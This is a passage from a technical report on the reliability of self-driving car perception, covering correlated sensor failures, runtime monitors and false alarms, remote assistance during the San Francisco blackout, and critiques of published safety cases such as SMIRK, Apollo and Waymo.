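| 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a joint miss a thousand times as likely. If joint misses must be kept to one in 10 million, independent channels could each miss about one object in 3,200, but channels with a correlation of 0.1 could each miss only one in a million.

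### Why channels fail together

In a common-cause failure, several channels fail at once for the same reason. Fog or smoke can impair cameras and lidar together. A dark tyre lying flat on the road gives a camera little contrast and a lidar few points. Two networks may have trained on the same recordings, or on labels that repeat the same mistake. Channels may also share a map. The mislabelled lane edge in Cruise's map would have misled the car however many sensors it carried. The fusion software that combines the channels is usually a single component, and a bad threshold there can discard an object that every sensor detected. Designers can also build the same assumption into every channel, such as that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks.

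Channels that share no components can still have correlated misses, because some scenes are harder than others. Suppose 999 encounters in 1,000 are so easy that neither channel ever misses the object. In the remaining one, perhaps a dark trailer across the road at dusk, each channel has a one in ten chance of missing it, whatever the other does. Each channel still misses one object in 10,000 on average, but the probability that both miss is

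0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵

or one in 100,000, the same as with a correlation of 0.1.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved a general version of this for computer programs. They imagine all the programmers who might have written a program, and define the difficulty θ of an input as the share of them whose version would fail on it. If two versions are picked at random, the probability that both fail on a random input is

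E(θ²) = (E(θ))² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance is how much the actual probability exceeds it. Versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate the effect with invented figures. No version fails on 99 per cent of inputs, but 10 per cent of versions fail on the hardest ones. A single version fails on about one input in 5,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail more than 100,000 times less often than a single version, but in their model the improvement is only about a hundredfold. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 versions in the model, compared with five if failures were independent. If more than half of all versions programmers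 might write would fail on an input, adding versions makes the vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

The theory also shows that a camera and a radar may fail together less often than independent channels would, if the scenes that are hard for one are easy for the other. A developer should therefore look for channels with different weaknesses, and channels can share weaknesses even if different teams build them.

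### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

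Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on every one of those tests. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same test.

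About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees. They had written different algorithms but misunderstood the geometry in the same way. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment by other researchers revealed ambiguities in it.

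This was one small program, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not apply to others. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the one with the most experience of similar systems made several of the shared mistakes. The experiment shows that an engineer cannot assume that versions will fail independently just because the programmers never spoke to each other, but it doesn't show that extra versions are useless.

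The question has become practical again because language models have made software much cheaper to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. Versions written by the same model may be even more alike than versions written by 27 students.

Testing can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions with more similar faults. If two perception teams fix every error that appears in the same recorded drives, both channels may still make errors in scenes missing from those recordings.

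### Correlated errors in neural networks

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how often neural networks make errors on the same images. They used small networks and simple public datasets of handwritten letters, colour photographs and three-dimensional digits.

| How the networks differed | Correlation between their errors |
|---|---|
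| Same training images, with the same or different network designs | 0.71 for letters, 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs |
| Different training images | 0.57 to 0.58 for letters, 0.65 to 0.66 for photographs |
| A strong penalty in training for making the same errors | Below 0.3 for letters, but accuracy fell from 91 to 72 per cent |
| Each network saw the digit from a different angle | About 0.25 |

Changing the network's design made almost no difference, but giving each network its own training images helped somewhat. A milder penalty for shared errors also helped, raising a pair's joint accuracy by almost one percentage point. Apart from pairs trained with a heavy penalty, those that saw the object from different angles had the lowest correlation. But if two detectors each missed one object in 10,000 and their misses had a correlation of 0.25, adding the second would reduce misses only fourfold.

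Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the letters and photographs by how certain the two networks were. For the least certain eighth of the images, the correlation was about 0.25 when the networks were trained on different images. For the most certain groups, it was close to 1. These groups presumably contained few errors, some of which may have been labeling mistakes. The pattern is still worrying because a car would normally treat agreement between two confident channels as the best sign that it can keep driving.

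These results give reason not to assume that sensor errors are independent, but they don't give the correlation for a real car. The networks were wrong on roughly 9 to 34 per cent of images, far more often than one in 10,000, and a different viewing angle is only a rough stand-in for a different sensor. The correlation may be lower for a camera and a radar, because they measure different things, or higher for very accurate detectors, if the only scenes they still miss are hard for every sensor.

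Gottschalk and colleagues also calculated how correlation would affect the cost of testing. On their most favourable assumptions, showing directly that a car's perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Two independent channels would reduce the number to 52 million images and the cost to about 40 million euros, at the same price per image. If the channels had a correlation of just 0.01, the number would rise to 37 billion images and the cost to about 29 billion euros.

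### Mobileye's case for separate channels

Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has based much of its safety argument for driverless cars on redundancy. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one on radar and lidar alone. Mobileye's product combines the two systems, each of which builds its own complete description of the surroundings. A common alternative is to merge the sensor data first and build a single description.

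In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) calculates that if this design's two channels each have one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours and fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate by testing the combined system would take 300 million failure-free hours, or 9 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Demonstrating one channel's rate would take 30,000 hours, or 900,000 miles. Weast estimates that 100 cars could do this in a few months. The shorter test matters even more if the developer has to repeat it after every software update.

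Weast exaggerates the difficulty of direct testing in one place, by converting 10 million hours at 30 miles an hour to 30 billion miles. The correct figure is 300 million miles, only slightly more than Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. Showing that failures occur no more than once in 10 million hours would take 900 million miles of driving without a failure. A large fleet could drive that far, but not for every version of its software.

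*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a Mobileye paper, allows for some dependence between channels. It considers a majority vote among three channels and assumes that any two fail together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. If each channel has at most a probability p of a dangerous miss and at most p of a dangerous phantom, the probability that the vote produces either is at most 6cp². For a target of one in a billion, the paper says that about 100,000 test examples would then be enough, instead of a billion.

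That saving requires c to be small. When each channel fails once in 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.1 makes c about 1,000. If the channels improve to one failure in 100,000 and the correlation stays the same, c rises to about 10,000, so the bound falls in proportion to p instead of p².

The paper argues from the physics of the sensors that c is small. Bad weather impairs cameras but has little effect on radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but are unlikely to confuse cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it may make the camera miss a real object and the lidar report a phantom one. These differences are a good reason to expect fewer joint misses than with two cameras. But lidar software that filters out reflections from fog may also filter out a real truck that the camera has missed.

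Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving the correlation between the channels' misses is low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. If two channels each miss one object in 10,000, this proof would take roughly 270 million encounters, compared with 300 million for the direct test. Both tests need so much data because they depend on how often the channels miss the same object, which is rare. A safety case for separate channels therefore has to rely heavily on engineering arguments that the channels share no important cause of failure.

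Mobileye's own material suggests shared sources of error that a reviewer should look for. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of slides by chief executive Shashua and chief technology officer Shalev-Schwartz, describes a large "teacher" network that trains the smaller networks used across the company's products, and software that produces many of the training labels automatically. If both channels learned from the same teacher or labels, they could make the same mistakes. Mobileye also uses a map compiled from data sent by customers' cars. If both channels use it, an outdated lane could cause errors in both.

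Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz have another argument for training the channels separately. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that a single network trained on all the sensors at once can rely on the ones that are easiest to learn from and take a very long time to benefit from the rest. This supports building separate channels even if their errors are somewhat correlated, but it does not justify multiplying their failure rates.

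### When every sensor detects the cones

Combining different kinds of sensors helps most when the error is a missed object. For example, radar can detect a stopped truck that low sun hides from a camera. The combination helps less when the software misinterprets objects that the sensors detected correctly. At a closed lane, the camera and lidar may both locate every cone correctly, but the car may still drive between the cones because its software treats the lane as open.

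Suppose both channels miss the cones at one closure in 100 million, and a shared interpretation stage misreads one closure in 10,000. The car then misreads about one closure in 10,000. A third sensor would not noticeably reduce that rate, because almost all the errors happen after detection.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* lists errors of this kind, which it calls "inaccurate semantic" mistakes, separately from missed and phantom objects. One example is getting the colour of a traffic light wrong. But its argument that sensors fail independently compares only the causes of missed and phantom objects. Some semantic information may come from only one type of sensor. The paper says cameras reveal lane markings, traffic lights and the intentions of pedestrians, but a lidar cannot detect whether a traffic light is red.

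Mobileye's design is better in this respect than a single shared interpretation, because each channel builds its own description of the scene. But separate channels may still make the same mistake, as the students did with geometry despite working separately. Another difficulty is that Mobileye counts a perception error only if it inevitably leads to a crash, so driving through an empty closed lane would not count. The company also says that two people asked whether there is a car ahead will give the same answer, which is usually true of cars but not of ambiguous lane closures.

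Voting is also harder when systems must determine where the lane goes rather than whether an object is there. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suggest using one system to predict the lane, another to check the prediction and a third to supply an alternative if the check fails. At least two of the three must be wrong for the result to be wrong. If each were independently wrong once in 10,000 times, the combination would fail about three times in 100 million. But if all three had learned to treat a gap between cones as an open lane, they would all fail at every lane closure with such a gap.

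Diversity of interpretation would require channels that use different evidence to determine what a scene means. One might detect the cones, another might check the road authority's list of closures, and a third might track whether other vehicles were leaving the lane. Their developers would need different training scenes, different people labelling them, and preferably different definitions of a closed lane. One channel could also treat a lane near roadworks as closed until there is clear evidence that it is open. This would produce more false alarms, and the car would need a safe response when the channels disagreed, such as slowing down early.

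Even very different sources can fail together. Suppose a car's vision system misreads one closure in 10,000, and the official list omits one closure in 20. If these errors were independent, both would fail at one closure in 200,000, which is within the harm equation's limit of one in 60,000. But the closures missing from the list are likely to be the improvised ones, such as a lane that police have just closed after a crash, and those may also have the strangest arrangements of cones. If half of the vision system's misreadings happened at closures missing from the list, both would fail at one closure in 20,000. The list would then halve the misreadings instead of reducing them twentyfold, leaving three times as many as the limit allows.

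## Can the system notice that it has misread the scene?

Suppose a car's camera software classifies a closed lane as open while its lidar software classifies it as closed. The conflict helps only if some component, called a runtime monitor, detects it and changes what the car does. The monitor has to detect that the current interpretation may be wrong early enough for the car to slow down, request human help or stop, but it does not have to work out the correct interpretation.

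### Five kinds of monitor

| Monitor | Errors it can catch | Errors it shares with the system it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimate | Faint, blurred or borderline objects | Confident mistakes |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | New weather, damaged sensors, strange objects | Familiar objects with an unfamiliar meaning |
| Consistency check over time and between sensors | Flickering labels, vanishing objects, one faulty sensor | Mistakes that persist or that every sensor makes |
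| Limit on planned motion | Plans that leave too little room to brake | Missing objects and wrong positions |
| Simple checker that can overrule the planner | Solid obstacles that the main software missed or mislabelled | Obstacles its own sensor misses, and rules that involve no obstacle |

An uncertainty estimate can be simply the score a network assigns to its top label. Engineers can get a better estimate by running the network several times with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and measuring how much the outputs differ. But every run uses the same training, so all of them may produce the same wrong label. Koopman warns that machine learning inherently tends to be over-confident in situations missing from its training data.

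Consistency checks compare readings over time and across sensors instead of relying on the network's own confidence. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's software repeatedly changed its label for the woman crossing the road. A monitor that counted those changes could have slowed the car well before the software recognised an emergency. When two sensors disagree, the conflict doesn't show which one is wrong, so the cautious response is to act on the more worrying reading. These checks miss errors that are steady and shared by every channel, such as when all of them read a blocked lane as open for ten seconds.

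Limits on planned motion mostly catch the planner's mistakes. A well-known rule from Mobileye, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, sets a minimum gap behind the vehicle ahead. In simplified form, the gap is

d = vt + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and b the braking it can count on, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and B is the hardest that vehicle could brake. If both travel at 29 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 46 metres. The rule would reject a plan to follow at 30 metres. But if perception places a truck 60 metres away when it is really 35 metres away, the rule approves a gap that is 11 metres too short.

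A simple checker uses its own, cruder view of the road. It may, for example, brake whenever enough lidar points lie in the car's path, whatever label the neural network gives them. Engineers can analyse a short program like this far more thoroughly than a neural network. The Volvo emergency braking that Uber switched off could have served as such a checker. A checker still needs to filter out spray and steam, and each filter might also remove a real object.

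### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Suppose a car dangerously misreads one scene in a million. Its monitor catches 99 per cent of these misreadings and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the other scenes. In a million scenes, the expected numbers are

true alarms = 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1

false alarms = 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

When the monitor raises an alarm, the chance that the car has misread the scene is only about one in 1,000. Even so, the monitor reduces unnoticed misreadings from one in a million scenes to one in 100 million. Whether it is worth having depends on what the car does at each alarm.

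The hypothetical fleet described earlier ran for 1,000,000 hours a year and misread 20 scenes. If each car meets 20 scenes an hour, the fleet misreads one scene in a million. The monitor would catch nearly all 20 misreadings but also raise 20,000 false alarms a year. If each false alarm stopped a car for a minute, the fleet would lose another 333 hours a year, and its availability would fall from 99.999 to 99.966 per cent.

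The operator could make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose it then raised a false alarm on one scene in 100,000 but caught only 60 per cent of the misreadings. False alarms would take up about three hours a year instead of 333, but the monitor would miss eight dangerous misreadings a year instead of one every five years.

Using the monitor where misreadings are more common lowers the ratio of false alarms to true ones. The car in the cone example misread one closure in 10,000, so the same monitor would raise about ten false alarms for each true one at closures. The car would need to know it may be near a closure, perhaps from a list of roadworks. Without limiting the monitor to closures, a second check that confirmed 99 per cent of true alarms and only 1 per cent of false ones would also leave about ten false alarms for each true one. But if low sun triggered both checks, the second would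 remove few of the false alarms.

A milder response, such as slowing from 65 to 45 miles an hour, may help most. This roughly halves the car's braking distance, and doing it for ten seconds adds about three seconds to the trip. That delay is acceptable even if the car slows down a thousand times for each real misreading, provided the traffic behind has room to slow down too.

### How well can software recognise the unfamiliar?

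Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case as an input that has almost no probability under the network's training data. Whether an input is a corner case therefore depends on the system, not on what people find difficult. They note that an earlier catalogue lists traffic jams as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have automated systems that operate only in traffic jams.

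One way to try to detect changes that affect a whole image, such as new weather, is to measure how strongly each part of a trained network responds, averaged across the image, and check whether the pattern is typical of the training images, which here showed European city streets. A simpler method, included for comparison, averages the uncertainty that two networks output for each pixel. The table shows the chance that each method ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

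| Unfamiliar images | Comparison with training images | Average uncertainty, first network | Average uncertainty, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 99.8 | 9.5 | 70.2 |
| Another driving dataset, with smaller differences | 99.9 | 37.0 | 18.5 |
| Real fog, rain, snow and night | 99.9 | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| City streets with added rain | 99.1 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| City streets with added fog | 84.5 | 50.2 | 66.0 |

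Average uncertainty did worse than guessing in seven of the ten tests. The first network's uncertainty was usually lower on Indian roads than on the kind of street it had trained on, which supports Koopman's warning about over-confidence.

Comparison with the training images worked much better, and its weakness with fog may not matter much. In a further test with three levels of artificial fog, its score rose from 68 per cent in the thinnest to 98.5 per cent in the thickest. The thin fog that it often missed also did the least harm to the networks' labelling of the scene, although three levels are too few to establish a general rule.

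False alarms are a bigger problem. Schmidt and colleagues also set the threshold so that the method classified 95 per cent of one group of images correctly, then measured its error rate on the other group. That rate ranged from 0.2 per cent at best to 64 per cent at worst, with fog. Whichever group was familiar, the method would raise false alarms on at least 0.2 per cent of familiar images at that threshold, twice the rate in the worked example.

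Software that averages over a whole image can also easily miss small details. The method did not reliably detect white patches that covered less than 0.7 per cent of the picture, and a distant row of cones may be that small. Schmidt and colleagues use a separate technique for small unfamiliar objects, which picked out a bear and a frisbee in sample photographs, but cones are familiar objects. Understanding that they close a lane may depend on events over several seconds, and the researchers leave such context to future work.

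### Linking uncertainty to risk

The same level of uncertainty matters more in fog at 50 kilometres an hour than in a bright car park at walking pace. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor for a self-parking car that accounts for this difference.

One approach starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces its possible causes back to conditions the car can measure, including rain, fog, light and speed. The result is turned into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The network also includes the detector's uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout, and the quality of the detector's training data and tests. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which simulations can refine. As the car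 drives, it enters the current conditions into the network and calculates how far to trust its detector.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate the method in a simulator but do not measure how many detection errors it catches or how many false alarms it raises. One set of rules their software learned from simulated drives also looks wrong. If fog has the same units there as in the rest of the paper, the rules for heavy rain at higher speeds accept visibility below about 2,600 metres and reject better visibility. An engineer could spot and remove such a rule, which is an advantage over a monitor that is a neural network. But the method can respond only to causes that somebody put in the diagram. If nobody thought of cones with a gap between them, confidence would stay high as the car drove through the gap.

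### Acting on the worst plausible case

A monitor can also correct perception's output without raising an alarm. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) do this in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* with a perception contract, which bounds perception error by listing the outputs that perception might produce for each true state of the road. Perception's actual outputs must stay within those bounds, and the controller must keep the car safe for any output inside them.

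The true state is unavailable while the car is driving, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. Given an output, they estimate the range of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. For example, if the detector reports a vehicle 40 metres ahead and the true distance could be anything from 28 to 45 metres, the controller treats the distance as 28 metres. They prove that the car stays safe as long as the true state is always within the estimated range.

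A network estimated the ranges after training on about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs from three hours of simulated driving. In the tests, a simulated car followed another vehicle on three roads, in six kinds of weather and with three controllers, giving 54 combinations. All 54 runs were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with two older published networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes. The correction made 33 of the other 45 runs safe (73 per cent), and those 33 took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception.

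In the 12 runs that remained unsafe, the true state fell outside the estimated range. On separate test data, the range contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time, so the condition for the proof failed for about one observation in 11. That is far too often for a target of one dangerous miss in 10 million encounters. The researchers also chose severe weather, so the 73 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary driving.

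The small loss of speed is the more promising result. Miao and colleagues make the car's caution proportional to its uncertainty, so it drives slightly more slowly instead of stopping at every alarm. The approach suits distances and positions, where one value is clearly more dangerous than another. It is harder to apply to a lane closure, because a car that treated a lane as closed whenever that reading was plausible would leave many open lanes.

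### Asking a person

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, who answer queries from the cars or suggest what the cars should do. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on replies from seven US companies, assistants generally do not steer or brake, although Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. Koopman argues that the safety of this arrangement depends on four conditions.

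The car has to detect when it needs help. If it confidently misreads a closed lane as open, nothing prompts it to send a request. People often sense that something is wrong before they understand it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes encountering a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave across a freeway to hold back traffic. Hogan was confused but slowed down and stayed behind them. The Waymo car mentioned earlier tried to overtake instead.

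A remote assistant may need more than the current video to understand the scene. Koopman gives the example of a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier. An assistant who sees only the road ahead may approve a path that the sign prohibited.

The assistant also needs enough time and the ability to do something useful. Markey's office is concerned about transmission delays, which average between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way at the companies that gave figures. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 7 metres in 250 milliseconds. But Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated situation, and in 20 seconds the car would travel almost 600 metres. When the assistant is giving advice, thinking time therefore matters far more than network delay. An assistant can help a car that has already stopped or slowed down, but not one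 about to enter a closed lane at full speed.

Finally, the assistant must rarely be wrong. In Austin, one wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a stopped school bus. All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That is believable if the advice would make the car hit something it has detected. It is much less believable when the car asks what a scene means, because it has already failed to work that out itself.

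False alarms make this condition harder to meet. An assistant who answers a thousand harmless questions for every dangerous one may stop looking closely, as Uber's operator did after many uneventful trips. None of the seven companies would disclose how often assistants step in, so outsiders cannot calculate the assistants' error rate.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

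The cars coped during the first few hours. Waymo (2026) says in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control*. That can be enough when cars request help at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of them request it at once. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive each minute, 300 will be waiting after half an hour, and the next car will wait seven and a half minutes. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are stuck that few are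 left to send new requests.

The filing counts 829 Waymo cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After over 96 per cent of those stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops for ordinary traffic, so it overstates the number caused by unanswered questions, and it doesn't show how many stops blocked somebody. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the commission stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". First responders had to move two cars themselves. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline they use to reach Waymo, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

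Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. He is largely right, since the cars seem to have recognised the dark signals correctly. But the software's rule for when to request confirmation was part of the problem. Waymo had introduced these requests early in its deployment, when its fleet was much smaller. They had in effect become false alarms, because the cars could usually handle dark signals without confirmation.

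Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of them. This should prevent the same queue from forming again, but it also removes some checks. Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the power cut, and a car that proceeds more decisively at a dark signal still has to detect any officer there. Waymo's November 2026 recall covered failures to obey officers at intersections, although that defect may be unrelated to the change.

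In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have needed to release them in a particular order. A system that treats each car's request separately could leave the whole line stuck. Smith also notes that if the power cut had brought down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any help.

### Where is it safe to stop?

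Several companies told Markey's office that a car that loses contact with its assistants will move to a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road. This assumes that the car can find a suitable place to stop and get there without help.

In the base-rate example, about one alarm in 1,000 reflects a real misreading. If one misreading in 50 leads to a crash, as in the cone example, driving on after an alarm carries a crash risk of about one in 50,000. Stopping is safer only if it causes a comparable crash less than about once in 50,000 stops. A stop at a quiet kerb probably meets this condition, but a stop in a fast freeway lane at night may not. If the car has stronger evidence of danger, such as a person directly ahead, an immediate stop is usually right even where stopping is risky.

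A safe stopping place is out of the way of traffic, visible to other drivers and clear of routes that emergency crews need. The car must also reach it using sensors and software that still work. The move itself can be dangerous, as it was when a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Drones have fewer options, because hovering drains the battery and landing requires clear ground.

Smith wants the industry's standard definitions to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. Waymo describes its cars as level 4, meaning they can handle all driving within their operational design domain without a person ready to take over. Smith says level 3, which relies on a person to take over, is arguably more accurate if a car waiting for help pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. The stricter definition would make it harder for a developer to count every stationary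 car as a safe outcome, although changing the label would not make the stop any safer.

A place where one car can stop safely may not be safe if a hundred cars stop. The mass stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan began when a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). There were minor collisions, and some passengers were stranded on an expressway. The doors opened, but a traffic police officer said some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic, GDN Online reports. Police said nobody was injured.

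## What do published safety cases argue, and where are they weak?

A safety case has to explain why the developer's evidence, such as test results, redundant sensors and a runtime monitor, is enough to show that the system is safe. Few complete cases are public. The most open one covers a braking system that runs only in a simulator. Waymo has published its method but not its full case.

### SMIRK, a complete case for a small system

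SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) published its software, training images and whole safety argument so that other researchers could study them. The argument follows AMLAS and draws on 34 documents, datasets and sets of test results.

When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes all these checks.

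Borg and colleagues claim that the pedestrian recognition software meets its safety requirements within a narrow operational design domain. The car drives on a single-lane country road at up to 70 kilometres an hour, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed. A driver remains in charge. The case does not cover anyone sitting or lying on the road, such as someone another car has knocked down.

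The requirements come mostly from earlier research papers rather than from a limit on deaths or injuries, and the argument assumes that the requirements are correct. The table compares four of them with results on 208,884 images that the developers had not used in training.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with the check for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93 per cent | 96.1 per cent | 94.4 per cent |
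| Misses within 50 metres | At most 7 per cent | 0.18 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1 per cent | 0.21 per cent | 0.015 per cent |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 metres | At most 1 per cent as written, 3 per cent as tested | 0.13 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

The detector alone made too many false detections. About half were pyramids classified as people, and most of the rest were distant children whose bounding boxes fitted badly. The check removed all the pyramids, and Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the check meets every requirement.

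For sequences of misses, that conclusion depends on which limit applies. The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1 per cent of sequences, but the team tested against a limit of 3 per cent. The system with the check has a rate of 2.3 per cent, so it meets the limit used in the test but not the written one. The detector alone meets both limits but makes too many false detections, so neither version satisfies all the requirements as written. One of the limits may be a clerical mistake. Developers may also have good reason to change a requirement after a test, and *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) allows for this, but they should record and justify the change.

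### The construction worker

The check for unfamiliar inputs made the system miss far more people, and nearly all of the additional misses involved one figure.

The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds images like those it was trained on well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests the image is unlike the training data. The training images showed only three simulated people: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. The final test used a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

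The check added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. According to the published counts for men, women and children, 2,546 of these (92 per cent) were images of the construction worker, the only man in the test. Each figure appeared in about a third of the images, so the system with the check missed him in roughly 8.5 per cent of his images within 50 metres. That is above the 7 per cent limit, although the average for all three figures is well below it.

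Borg and colleagues examine children, the most difficult group, and show that the system meets the required limits for them. They do not highlight the system's fault with the worker, although the software is also required to identify pedestrians whatever they look like. The fault probably arose because his work clothes were unfamiliar to the system. A similar fault in a driverless car could endanger real road workers.

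SMIRK also ignores an object for the rest of the encounter once the check has rejected it, so one mistaken rejection can cause a long series of misses. Borg and colleagues favoured rejection because a driver can brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but can do little about sudden braking for something that isn't there. A driverless car has no driver to brake for the missed pedestrian, so it would need to slow down when its monitor flagged an object as unfamiliar.

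The system-level tests did not reveal the problem. Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of settings appeared at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started within 20 metres of the car, too close for SMIRK to stop in time. Only four of the scenarios included the worker. If SMIRK failed to brake for him in one encounter out of 12, it would still pass all four tests about 70 per cent of the time.

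The simulator limits the evidence further. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and the only objects that SMIRK must distinguish from people are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the negative examples much less varied than those on a real road. Their case is still valuable, partly because readers can find the worker's results and recalculate them.

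### Apollo on a Dutch highway

Researchers can also assess someone else's design. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) examines the perception software in version 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, for use on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270 highway in the Netherlands.

The assessors described the road and identified what could go wrong there. They turned these hazards into safety goals for the whole vehicle, then derived goals for individual components using fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to its possible causes. They wrote 58 safety requirements from these goals, some for conventional software and some specific to machine learning, and then searched Apollo's design for features that would satisfy each one.

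Apollo met 38 of the 58 requirements (66 per cent) but not most of those specific to machine learning. The overall figure is therefore too favourable to the learned components, which are the most likely source of a misread scene.

A design-level assessment shows only whether the software includes a suitable measure. A comparison between camera and lidar, for example, could still miss half of the errors it is meant to catch. A missing feature is a clearer finding, though a developer could still meet the underlying safety goal in a way the assessors did not consider. The study provides little evidence about how often Apollo would misread the A270, but it shows where a developer would have to add something before arguing that such misreadings are rare.

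### Waymo's method without its numbers

Waymo described its safety approach in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), when its cars had driven only 74,000 miles without a human driver. The approach has three layers: the vehicle and its hardware, driving behaviour, and fleet operation. In the behaviour layer, Waymo evaluates whether the car avoids crashes, completes its trips and follows the rules of the road. The evidence comes from hazard analysis, scenario tests and large simulations. Some of these simulations estimate what the car would have done if a test driver had not taken over.

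A car that drives through an empty closed lane avoids a crash and completes its trip, so only the third measure could register the error, and only if the evaluators knew the lane was closed.

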